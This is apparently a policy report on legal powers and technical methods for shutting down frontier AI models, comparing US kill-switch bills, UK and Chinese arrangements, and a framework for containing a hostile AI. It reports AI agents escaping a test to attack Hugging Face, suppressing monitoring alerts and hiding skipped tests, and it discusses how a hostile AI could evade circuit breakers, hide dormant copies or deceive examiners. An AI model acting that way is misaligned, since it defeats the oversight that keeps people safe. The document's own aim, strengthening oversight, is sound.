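The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a ready-made plan for shutting down compromised systems. A government with such a plan would still need legal authority to carry it out, since most of the systems belong to private companies. The United States has no law written for that purpose, although members of Congress have proposed several.

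The federal government came closest to shutting down a frontier model in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used trade law to restrict two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, allowing the model to find software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. The export controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

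Nobody had lost control of those models and Anthropic obeyed, yet the order cut off far more people than it covered. A law for real emergencies has to specify what evidence justifies an order, who gives it, exactly what it switches off, and how people can challenge and end it.

### What the federal government has in place

American planning for AI emergencies is older than the current bills. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues examined whether the federal government could detect and respond to three kinds of crisis: a powerful system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a model's weights, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They borrowed their approach from counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing their timing or form. Within two years, milder versions of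 two of these crises had happened. OpenAI's agents escaped a test, and a bypass that involved hacking rather than biology led to the June export controls.

The Trump administration's arrangements mostly cover the period before a model's release. An article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes an executive order of 2 June that asked companies to let the government measure their models' hacking abilities, with access up to 30 days before wider release. Participation was voluntary, but by October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing the resulting system as "de facto" licensing. The administration had not published the framework behind the system, so outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

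The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Little is public about its remit. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Auditors could make an emergency less likely and might give the government earlier warning of one, but they could not stop a model themselves. A task force can usefully coordinate the agencies that would have to respond, but it has to rely on the legal powers those agencies already hold, and the June episode suggests that these are poorly suited to the job.

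### The proposals and where they stand

The most direct proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop their models, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order them to use it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it hasn't passed by then, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

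The FRONTIER Act is a broader bill on transparency and audits that also contains an emergency power. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version, but not the bill text. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

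On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It had become a discussion draft by 4 December, but nobody has formally introduced it. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of three frontier AI bills now under discussion. The third is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

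California's plan is at an even earlier stage. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) recommends that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown. These are recommendations for new law, and Newsom leaves office in January, so the next governor will have to take them up with the legislature.

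The table compares the four on the questions above. For the FRONTIER Act, it uses the July version, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes in detail.

| Proposal | Evidence needed | Who decides | What an order can stop | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A "covered incident" has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | A model, or access for some or all users | No end date; appeal to the Secretary or a court |
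| FRONTIER Act (July) | A written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | Secretary of Commerce | Development, deployment or internal use of a model | After 45 days if provisional, 90 if final; renewable on a fresh finding |
| SAFE AI Act | A "serious and immediate danger" | Secretary of Commerce | Dangerous models | Sponsors promise due process |
| California's recommendations | An emergency | The state | A company's models | The announcement gives no terms |

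### What evidence would justify an order

The Kill Switch Act has the most concrete trigger. Any of four events outside testing would count as a covered incident:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
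- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The second item is hard to meet, and the last two are very easy to meet. Zhang's study of coding agents found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of real sessions. If even a fraction of those sessions met the bill's definition of concealment, companies would have to send the department thousands of reports, and the department would have legal grounds to act against nearly every large developer at any time. The bill does require an order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. That requirement would be the main way to distinguish an incident that warrants a shutdown from one in which an agent hid a skipped test.

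The trigger also comes late, because an order is lawful only once an incident "has occurred". If laboratory tests showed that a widely used model would sabotage power-grid software under conditions that utilities were about to create, the department could not order anything under this bill. The misbehaviour would have happened only in a test. The July FRONTIER Act handles this case better because its trigger is a risk. The Secretary of Commerce would have to find a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would also have to involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

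Despite those numbers, the FRONTIER Act's trigger is vague. The summary defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". But a risk is only a possibility of harm, so it can be present today even if the harm is years away. Read literally, the definition would let a Secretary treat almost any dangerous model as an imminent threat. The drafters could fix this by requiring the harm itself to be imminent.

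The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of both triggers. The Kill Switch Act excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began inside such a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exercise was still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Both readings are reasonable, and officials would have had to choose between them while the agents were running. The bill fits the attack poorly because it was drafted before anyone outside the two companies knew of the attack. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the text on Lieu's website has a print date of 13 July.

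The bill's definition of a covered company creates another gap. A company must offer the technology to others and, with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "the technology" means a particular model, a model released in 2026 would have no revenue from 2025, so the newest systems could fall outside the law in the year when people understand them least. DHS could close this gap without going back to Congress, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of the law taking effect and every year after that. Narrowing the exclusion for testing would probably take an amendment, because the bill doesn't let DHS rewrite the definition of covered incidents.

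Under the FRONTIER Act, testing would not have been an obstacle in July, but officials would have had to argue from an intrusion with limited immediate consequences that the agents could foreseeably do a billion dollars of damage. They could have cited how quickly the agents moved through Hugging Face's systems, but a cautious Secretary might well have declined to make the argument.

### Who would decide

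Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence. The FRONTIER and SAFE bills give the decision to the Secretary of Commerce. CISA knows infrastructure and responds to cyberattacks, so it can better judge how an incident is affecting hospitals and power companies. Commerce has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models and would be better at judging what a model might do next.

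Congress would have to choose between the July FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act, or at least make the powers they grant compatible. The FRONTIER Act would allow federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's own procedure. If Congress also passed the Kill Switch Act unchanged, a developer that received an order from DHS could argue in court that only the Secretary of Commerce had the authority to give it.

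Whoever decides on a shutdown will need staff who understand the evidence. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the July bill gives many duties to an office it hardly sets up. A new under secretary would write the rules, license outside verifiers, review incident reports and consult with the Secretary on emergency orders. This is a serious weakness, because a Secretary without technical staff would have to rely on a developer's own account of how dangerous its model is when deciding whether to shut it down. Senior officials in the European exercises had to rely on such an account.

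*The FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes two ways for a warning to reach the Secretary. Independent verification organisations would assess the largest developers and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. However, the government must first license a verifier able to do the work, and developers would then have a year to hire one. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents directly. The Kill Switch Act relies on company reports that can take up to 15 days, which is longer than the agents' July campaign against Hugging Face and OpenAI.

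The same bill text would require each large developer to register three named contacts with the government, which could matter a good deal in a crisis. RAND's players worried about whether they could reach the companies behind compromised machines. The provision would give officials someone to call, though it doesn't require the contacts to answer at night.

A state shutdown power could also create conflicts with the federal government. California, where several frontier developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, could order a model offline while the federal government was using it to defend its networks. All the recent proposals in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place, and none of the public summaries explains which order a company should follow if the two governments disagree. Congress could solve this by letting states act first in an emergency and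 giving a federal official a short period to confirm or overrule them.

### What an order would switch off

"Shutting down an AI" can mean cutting off one suspicious customer, stopping all sales of a model, or ending every use of it, including by the developer's own staff. The July attack came entirely from agents that OpenAI was running for itself, so an order to close customer accounts would not have stopped any of it. The July FRONTIER Act expressly covers internal use. A Kill Switch order could stop a model from running anywhere in the company, but only if the model counts as covered technology belonging to a covered company, and it is unclear whether an unreleased model would.

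The Kill Switch Act would usefully require the department to consider a graduated system when writing its rules. This includes slowing a model down, reducing its computing power, disabling a particular ability, suspending it, and moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The system is close to the escalation ladder that Gruetzemacher recommends, except that one Secretary could authorise every step. Switching to an earlier version would spare many users an outage, but it would be a poor choice if that version had the same fault, and in July agents running two different OpenAI models joined the same attack.

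The department must also consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure, but only when it writes the rules. The test for emergency orders is whether the action is proportionate to the incident, and it doesn't cover the harm that the shutdown itself could do. An official could therefore lawfully switch off a model that hospitals were relying on. A short amendment requiring the Secretary to weigh that harm before each order, or soon afterwards if there is no time, would be one of the easiest improvements to make.

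After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records of its activity, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then check compliance through an audit, remote data or an inspection. This check may be the most valuable part of the procedure, because a company can overlook a running model, as OpenAI did with one version of its research model in July. Investigators need the weights, but preserving them means that the order contains the model and leaves neutralising it for later.

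A shutdown order can work only if the company still controls its model. Lieu's office acknowledges that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, and calls them "a difficult problem" because companies cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. Stolen weights pose the same problem. A shutdown law is therefore mainly a defence against a system that runs on its developer's own computers or on cloud computers the developer rents. It would cover the July incident and probably the most likely near-term incidents, but not the scenario that RAND's players faced in their second turn.

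Enforcement would not be immediate, because a company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. At the maximum rate, a company that earned just the qualifying $500 million a year from its technology would lose a year of that revenue in 25 days. For the largest developers, which earn many times more, the fine might cost less than a long shutdown. The July FRONTIER Act sets a lower maximum fine of $10 million per violation per day but makes wilful violations a crime, which executives may take more seriously. In an emergency that unfolded over hours, either government would depend on the company's willingness to act or on reaching a judge quickly.

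### How an order would be challenged and ended

A developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider a Kill Switch order. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days. Asking the Secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order, which makes sense, since a hostile system could do great damage in the meantime. But the order would have no expiry date, and the bill contains no test for when the Secretary must lift it.

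The July FRONTIER Act would set much better limits on orders to restrict a model. A provisional order could rest on a preliminary judgement and would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, so the government could restrict a model for up to 135 days before it had to renew its finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the company met them or the risk had passed. At a hearing, the burden would be on the government to justify the order.

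The two-stage design suits AI incidents because officials could act on the first day with little certainty and then have six weeks to find out whether they were right. Automatic expiry is a risk with a hostile system, because the restrictions could lapse before investigators found any dormant copies it had left behind. The Secretary could guard against this by requiring the developer to prove it had removed those copies before lifting the order.

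According to Hashim and colleagues, the Secretary of Commerce could use the SAFE AI Act's emergency power to issue halting orders almost as soon as the law passed, while most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months. Those measures include placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. For the first year and a half, the Secretary could therefore stop a model but would not have the evaluators whose evidence should inform that decision. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the power as "targeted" and subject to due process, but gives no deadlines or route of appeal.

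### The dispute over kill-switch laws

In an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) objected that it remained "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. The public was receptive to drastic measures at the time. They cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half thought that development should pause.

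The Kill Switch Act only partly deserves the criticism that it is vague. It names the official, lists the actions and defines the incidents, but some of its definitions are far too broad. The SAFE AI Act's announcement and California's are vaguer, because "serious and immediate danger" and "an emergency" could mean almost anything until lawmakers define them.

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act mostly argue from the absence of any existing law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that "no law guarantees" that companies building the most powerful models can shut them down when they malfunction or slip out of control. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) compared the bill to keeping a foot ready at the brake. Lieu wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process". Steinhauser's point strongly supports the first half of the bill,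 which would require developers to be able to shut down their models. It is hard to think of a good reason for a developer to run a powerful model that it cannot stop, and the July incident showed that even a cooperative company may take days to find everything it needs to turn off. His point gives less support to the second half, which would let the government order a shutdown, because a company can be able to stop its model even if the government cannot force it to.

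The best argument for giving a government the power to order a shutdown is that a developer has mixed motives. It loses money and time when a model stops, and OpenAI's staff let tests continue after warnings in May and June. An outside official wouldn't have that stake in continuing, but would have known about those warnings only if somebody had reported them. The power is therefore much less useful without the reporting and access the government needs to know when to use it.

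The supporters' weakest answer is to the objection that a shutdown would harm people who depend on the model. If AI is as critical to government and banking as ARI argues, switching off a model could itself cause an emergency. In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models because of a problem with safeguards that most of them had nothing to do with. Graduated measures and backups would help, and the Kill Switch Act encourages both, but a hospital would need to have its backup in place before a shutdown was ordered.

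Critics also have reason to worry about abuse. The triggers are so broad that a president who disliked a developer, or favoured its competitor, could probably find a covered incident to act on. Public-records laws would not apply to the non-public information that companies submit under the Kill Switch Act, so outsiders would struggle to check the evidence behind an order. The Secretary would have to report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline. A court could eventually overturn a bad order, though perhaps after customers had moved elsewhere.

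The government can already disrupt a frontier model, as it did in June by imposing export controls under a law that was never meant for the purpose. A statute with a defined trigger, a time limit and a burden of proof could therefore leave officials with less arbitrary power than they have today, though supporters have not made much of this reply. It holds only if the new procedure replaces the improvised ones. The July FRONTIER Act has a clause that does this, at least for orders based on catastrophic risk, but the Kill Switch Act does not. The FRONTIER Act is the better model on this objection, as it is on review, and the Kill Switch Act's duty to maintain and verify a shutdown capability would be a sensible addition to it.

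Some of the bill's supporters do not treat shutdown powers as the first priority. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders with what they considered the minimum for a federal law: binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They did not include emergency shutdown powers. These priorities seem right, because a government that has already set standards and seen the audits will be far better prepared to decide whether an emergency shutdown is justified.

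State law has been the main political obstacle to federal legislation. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, the areas where California's existing law is strongest. Trahan's November revision would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one. Lieu has told the industry that its choice is between federal rules and 50 sets of state rules, but rejects any bill that would stop states from exceeding federal standards.

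### The United Kingdom

Britain has a research institute that studies loss of control over AI, but ministers have no law designed to stop it. In September 2025 CLTR, the think tank that runs the Loss of Control Observatory, published a report on the country's readiness for AI security incidents. As Gevao recounts in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, CLTR found that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", and called safeguards that rely on companies' voluntary commitments "imperfect and fragile".

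CLTR proposed that a planned AI bill should let ministers obtain information from AI companies during a crisis, direct their actions, and restrict access to their models if necessary. Companies would have to report serious incidents. The think tank modelled the wider plan on Britain's approach to biological security, with regular readiness tests that include the leading AI companies, and cited COVID-19 as evidence that governments should prepare for unlikely disasters.

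Ministers do have general emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or security and existing law is not enough. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and Parliament must approve them within seven days of receiving them. Ministers could probably use them to close a data centre in Britain, but it is unclear whether they would apply to a model running abroad. No government has tested the powers on an AI company, and ministers used other laws even for the pandemic. CLTR's finding is therefore best read as a judgement that Britain lacks powers it could use quickly and with confidence in a crisis.

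In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked the government what mechanisms coordinate its preparations for loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the technology department, replied in writing on 5 March. He described research by the AI Security Institute and a fund distributing up to £27 million for alignment work, and said the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps. He did not name a coordinating mechanism. Research on whether models might evade control is useful, but hospital trusts and power companies would also need to know whom to call if one did.

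On 14 September the government's refusal to adopt a kill switch became public. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports the argument that Britain would still be at the mercy of superintelligences "created in the US". This is a sound warning against relying on a British switch, because the leading models run mostly on foreign companies' computers and a minister in London cannot stop them. It is a weaker reason for having no power at all. An order could still disconnect a dangerous service from British hospitals or stop copies running in British data centres, which might prevent a week of disruption from becoming a prolonged national crisis.

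Britain is also exposed to shutdowns that it doesn't order. The June export controls were aimed at foreign nationals, so British users would have lost the two Anthropic models even if American users had not. The Kill Switch Act would require a developer to warn affected users where practicable, but would not require it to warn allied governments. A British plan would need an arrangement with Washington for notice of an American shutdown, as well as a way to request one. The Cabinet Office's work on incidents involving AI agents, announced in October, would be a natural place to start.

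### China

China already has a general structure for emergencies and is extending it to AI. Its Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, divides the state's work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. Officials grade warnings in four colours, from blue to red, and higher levels of government take charge as an emergency becomes more serious. The authorities must end emergency measures once the danger is under control.

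In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a study session of the Communist Party's Politburo that China should build systems for monitoring AI technology, warning of its risks and responding to emergencies. An updated national emergency plan, published two months earlier, listed AI among the risks that officials should prepare for. These statements give ministries and provinces a reason to start planning, but they do not define an AI emergency or specify which warning colour would apply to an AI agent that disobeys instructions.

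*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes a way to fill that gap. It says China's response phase is better developed for AI than the two phases before it, and suggests borrowing from the safety policies that frontier developers in other countries publish. Developers would test models for dangerous abilities before release and decide in advance which protections each level of danger requires. A test result could then trigger a warning, much as a river gauge does for a flood.

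The proposal fits Chinese law well and would give officials a trigger for acting before any damage occurs. However, it depends on those tests, and models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

China is ahead of the United States and Britain in settling who can order a shutdown, because its officials already have broad authority to direct companies in an emergency. But a Chinese company would have much less chance of overturning a mistaken order than an American developer would under the FRONTIER Act, so errors could last longer. The authority is also least effective over models with published weights, the area where China's AI industry is strongest. Beijing could order a Chinese developer to stop serving such a model within hours, but copies would keep running in countries where the order has no force.

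## Containing a hostile AI and removing it

People can shut down an AI only if they can reach the machines it is using. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), switching a system off is often an effective safeguard, but only if people recognise the danger in time, can trace it to components within their reach, and can stop it without creating a greater hazard. An AI that had spread to other people's computers would be much harder to stop than OpenAI's agents were in July, because no single operator could see or control all of it.

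Gruetzemacher therefore starts from what an AI needs to keep operating. Responders contain it by taking one or more of those things away.

### What a hostile AI depends on

Gruetzemacher lists five dependencies, roughly in order of how much harm people would suffer if responders shut them down:

- data centres, which supply computing power
- networks, which connect copies of the AI to each other and to the systems they want to affect
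- autonomous robots, which can do physical work without people
- production, such as the factories that make chips and spare parts
- the generation and distribution of power

An AI would need all five to operate worldwide, but it could survive in one place with only some of them. A single data centre with its own generators could keep a copy running after the rest of the world had gone offline.

In 2026 the first two matter most. People still build the chips, repair the servers and run the power stations, so a hostile AI would not need robots or factories of its own unless it meant to do without people. Stopping chip production would also take a long time to have any effect, because existing chips would keep working. The order of the list is debatable too, since disabling every autonomous robot in a country today would probably do less harm than disconnecting its networks.

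Cutting grid power to stop a hostile AI would hurt nearby residents first. Large data centres usually have backup generators and could keep running while homes lost heating and water pumps stopped. If the data centre's operator is willing to help, switching off the servers is quicker and harms far fewer people.

Responders can sometimes cut off a single program instead of a whole server. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that a model only produces output, and an ordinary program has to act on it. When a model writes an email, for example, the program that holds the account sends it. An operator can stop that program by revoking its password or digital key, whatever the model produces, which is a good reason to put the controls outside the model. Revoking keys works only if the operator knows about every key, including any that the AI has created for itself.

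Gruetzemacher does not assume that responders will know which computers the AI is using. If they don't know, they may have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately, which is the source of most of the concern about collateral harm. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it.

### Circuit breakers for accidents

Gruetzemacher compares circuit breakers, the tool recommended for accidents, with three existing safety mechanisms. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, and close early if it falls 20%. Power grids automatically disconnect some customers or equipment when the current's frequency moves too far from normal. Nuclear reactors have an emergency shutdown, called a scram, that stops the chain reaction within seconds.

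In all three, an instrument measures a quantity and trips the breaker at a limit people agreed on beforehand, so nobody has to establish the cause first. The interruption works because it stops the process that feeds the problem, such as panicked selling or a chain reaction. A similar breaker could halt a group of AI purchasing agents if their orders rose a hundredfold in a minute, and engineers could look for the reason afterwards.

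Gruetzemacher would place circuit breakers at several levels. A company could limit how many decisions its agents make per minute and require a person to approve some of them. A country could prepare to separate its networks into sections, and governments could agree on procedures for shutting systems down in several countries at once. Gruetzemacher argues that people can design and install circuit breakers now with relatively little political difficulty. That is convincing for a company's own systems, but an international shutdown procedure would require governments to agree on who may start it, which is unlikely to be easy.

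The comparison fails when the system being stopped can adapt, because it could learn where the limit is and stay just below it, which a power grid cannot do. Markets are a closer comparison because traders can anticipate a halt. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they closed the market early on two days. Its regulator acknowledged a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before the halt, which helps trigger it.

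A hostile AI could undermine a circuit breaker more than nervous traders do. It might keep its activity below the limit that trips the breaker, or interfere with the instrument that measures that activity. California says in its lawsuit that OpenAI has already disclosed that agents suppressed monitoring alerts. A hostile AI might also trip the breaker repeatedly until tired operators raised the limit. Even the quick reset, which limits disruption after an accident, would be a weakness because it would reconnect the AI.

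### An escalation ladder for adversaries

Gruetzemacher's escalation ladder starts with isolating particular systems, then moves to disrupting networks and finally to shutting down infrastructure. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, in which graduated steps show an opponent resolve while leaving it a way to back down. Gruetzemacher uses the ladder less for signalling than to keep the response proportionate and make clear who may authorise it.

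How well a ladder works depends on how capable the AI is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. Gruetzemacher combines these two measures into four cases:

| | Not yet embedded | Deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable | A nuisance that resists shutdown but is not a serious containment problem | A swarm of simple agents that copy themselves across clouds and consumer devices |
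| Highly capable | A system that has just escaped and still relies on computers that responders can identify | A sophisticated AI that seeks power and has prepared for countermeasures |

Escalating one step at a time is hardest to justify when a system has just escaped. For a short period the system is dangerous but has no backup, so a strong measure taken early could prevent the need for a much more drastic one later. If officials start with closer monitoring and wait, they may use up that period. They should therefore be able to skip steps when they have good evidence that an advanced system has escaped, even though this weakens the safeguard of gradual approval.

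### The three severity classes

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much critical infrastructure responders would have to restrict. Class 0 requires no significant restrictions, Class 1 requires significant restrictions, and Class 2 requires a widespread emergency shutdown.

| Class | Measures for an accident | Measures for an adversary | Who decides | Harm from the measures |
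|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | The developer or data-centre operator | Disruption in one data centre at most |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks, emergency control of computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, disabling of robots, an international response | Regulators for accidents; national security leaders for adversaries | Severe economic damage and supply-chain failures, especially after several days |
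| 2 | Shutdowns in several countries, separation of infrastructure across borders | Shutdown of power and production | The highest political level | Loss of medical care, food and water, possibly for billions of people |

Class 0 measures are by far the cheapest. Gruetzemacher thinks that probably only developers can keep an adversarial incident within this class, unless governments regulate much more heavily. But the class describes the response rather than the damage, so an incident like the earlier malware example could do enormous harm and still be Class 0.

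The rule for moving up a class is that the incident should be doing roughly as much damage as the measures themselves would. This is sensible for an accident, where the damage so far may be a fair guide to what comes next. It works poorly against an adversary if officials count only damage that has already happened, because a hostile AI could spread quietly for weeks before doing serious damage. They would do better to compare the harm they expect from waiting with that from acting, though both estimates would be rough.

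A Class 2 response could kill many people even if it succeeded. Gruetzemacher puts it at the top of the ladder, alongside last resorts such as an electromagnetic pulse, and reserves it for when humans are about to lose power over the future. Circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 responses because a false trip would be catastrophic. Yet Gruetzemacher lists international shutdowns as Class 2 circuit breakers for accidents, and allows automatic triggers with extreme thresholds if an AI has already left people unable to act. These statements are hard to reconcile, and it would be safer to have no automatic Class 2 measures until somebody has shown that the triggers are reliable.

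Gruetzemacher presents the framework as preliminary. The boundaries between classes are unclear, the distinction between circuit breakers and escalation needs more work, and there is no plan for cooperation between countries.

### One incident, from a data centre to the national network

A hypothetical case shows what officials would have to verify at each step. Suppose a developer's monitor finds agents in one data centre connecting to outside machines without permission. On-call staff pause the agents and cut the data centre's outside connections. If only researchers use the data centre, staff can act on weak evidence, because a mistake would lose the researchers only a few hours of work.

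Before anyone goes further, investigators have to find out whether anything is still operating elsewhere. If activity on the outside machines stops once the data centre is isolated, the model was probably running only there and acting through its connections, as OpenAI's agents did in July. If the activity continues, the agents may have left ordinary programs behind, which security teams can remove like other malware. Worse, a copy of the model may be running somewhere else. Evidence for that would include a very large transfer of data before the isolation, or outside activity that keeps adjusting to the defenders' actions. An end to the activity is weaker evidence than its continuation, because a hostile system might have reason to stop temporarily.

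If the activity continues and adapts, officials would next ask several cloud companies to shut down whole clusters, which is a Class 1 measure. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to require restrictions on only two or three data centres, because an AI that has spread beyond one has probably spread widely. Before asking, officials would need evidence that the AI was using those clusters, such as chips running work that no customer could account for. They would also need to know which hospitals and payment systems relied on the same machines.

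Gruetzemacher warns that Class 1 measures work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can control. If it has already moved to consumer devices, shutting down the cloud would hurt cloud customers and leave the AI running. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, reports that since August the European Commission has had the legal authority to order a general-purpose model off the EU market, but withdrawing a product does not remove stolen copies.

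If shutting down the clusters fails, national leaders might restrict the network by blocking some kinds of traffic or by separating hospitals, power companies and government offices from the public internet. They would have to verify that the AI was still active, that it needed the network to coordinate or reach its targets, and that ambulance crews and the responders themselves could communicate without the network. A complete shutdown is not necessary to disrupt the AI, according to Gruetzemacher, but copies would probably keep spreading in other countries.

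Lifting containment measures requires as much checking as imposing them. Before reconnecting a section of the network, investigators should find out how the AI got out, close that route, replace the passwords and keys it could have taken, and search the section. They can then reconnect a few essential services and watch them for a time before adding more. If the activity returns, they disconnect that section again.

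Officials need not lift the measures in the order they imposed them. The network restriction would do the most harm each day, so they would want to lift it first, and they could if shutting down the clusters was enough to contain the AI. Gruetzemacher describes a similar case in which responders replace one measure with another. After cutting the power, they disable the networks before restoring it.

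Officials would struggle to settle all this for the first time during an attack. In the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran, one of the participants' priorities was to agree on escalation thresholds in advance.

### Why removal has to come before reopening

If officials end the shutdown while a copy of the AI survives, the second emergency may be worse than the first, because the AI may have learned from its failure and the public will have less patience for another shutdown.

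AI systems that become dangerous by accident are often simple to neutralise. In January 2026, many agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source program, interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Gruetzemacher cites this as an example of unplanned coordination. If such coordination became dangerous, closing the site that made it possible might be enough to stop it.

A hostile AI would try to survive. It might have hidden dormant copies that would restart when conditions improved. A contained copy that was still running might deceive the people examining it or persuade them to release it. Investigators will want to keep one copy to find out what went wrong, as OpenAI did when it quarantined the weights of the research model behind the July attack, but they should keep it where it cannot run.

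Before that attack, OpenAI had rebuilt its package server, which happened to erase the agents' message board. It then resumed testing too soon, with the same model and before anyone had dealt with the agents' tendency to break out. The agents soon built a new board.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, after the attack on Hugging Face, the company paused all frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume, and a significant amount was still on hold in mid-August. Gruetzemacher recommends a similar approach for whole data centres, which would restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis and stay in it until responders had confirmed that the threat was gone.

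The restoration of Anthropic's two suspended models in June is another precedent for reopening in stages. Perez recounts that access returned gradually and that the worldwide release on 1 July came after a filter had been trained to block the known bypass. Investigators could easily check that the filter worked by trying the bypass again. With a hostile AI, they would have to show that no copy remained anywhere, and no test can prove that. They could search thoroughly, reinstall software from clean sources and wait, but the restrictions would keep causing harm while they waited.

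The surest solution is to replace the affected computers and network equipment, or never to reconnect them. Gruetzemacher doubts that a society would choose this unless the damage was already close to existential. In most incidents, officials will have to decide how much remaining risk to accept. They can take more risk with services that are easy to disconnect again, and should wait longer before returning control of a power station to software the AI once had access to.

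### The shutdown tools companies have now

OpenAI has described its tools in the most detail. In its new monitoring system, small programs inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. People still make the final decision, under the 30-minute rule introduced after the July attack. OpenAI told two members of Congress in September that it was building automated shutdown, but Constantin reports that it declined to give them the logs from July. Outsiders therefore have to rely mainly on the company's own analysis to judge whether the new system would have stopped the agents.

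OpenAI has also stopped a model before an emergency. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways earlier tests had missed. Staff used those failures to design new tests.

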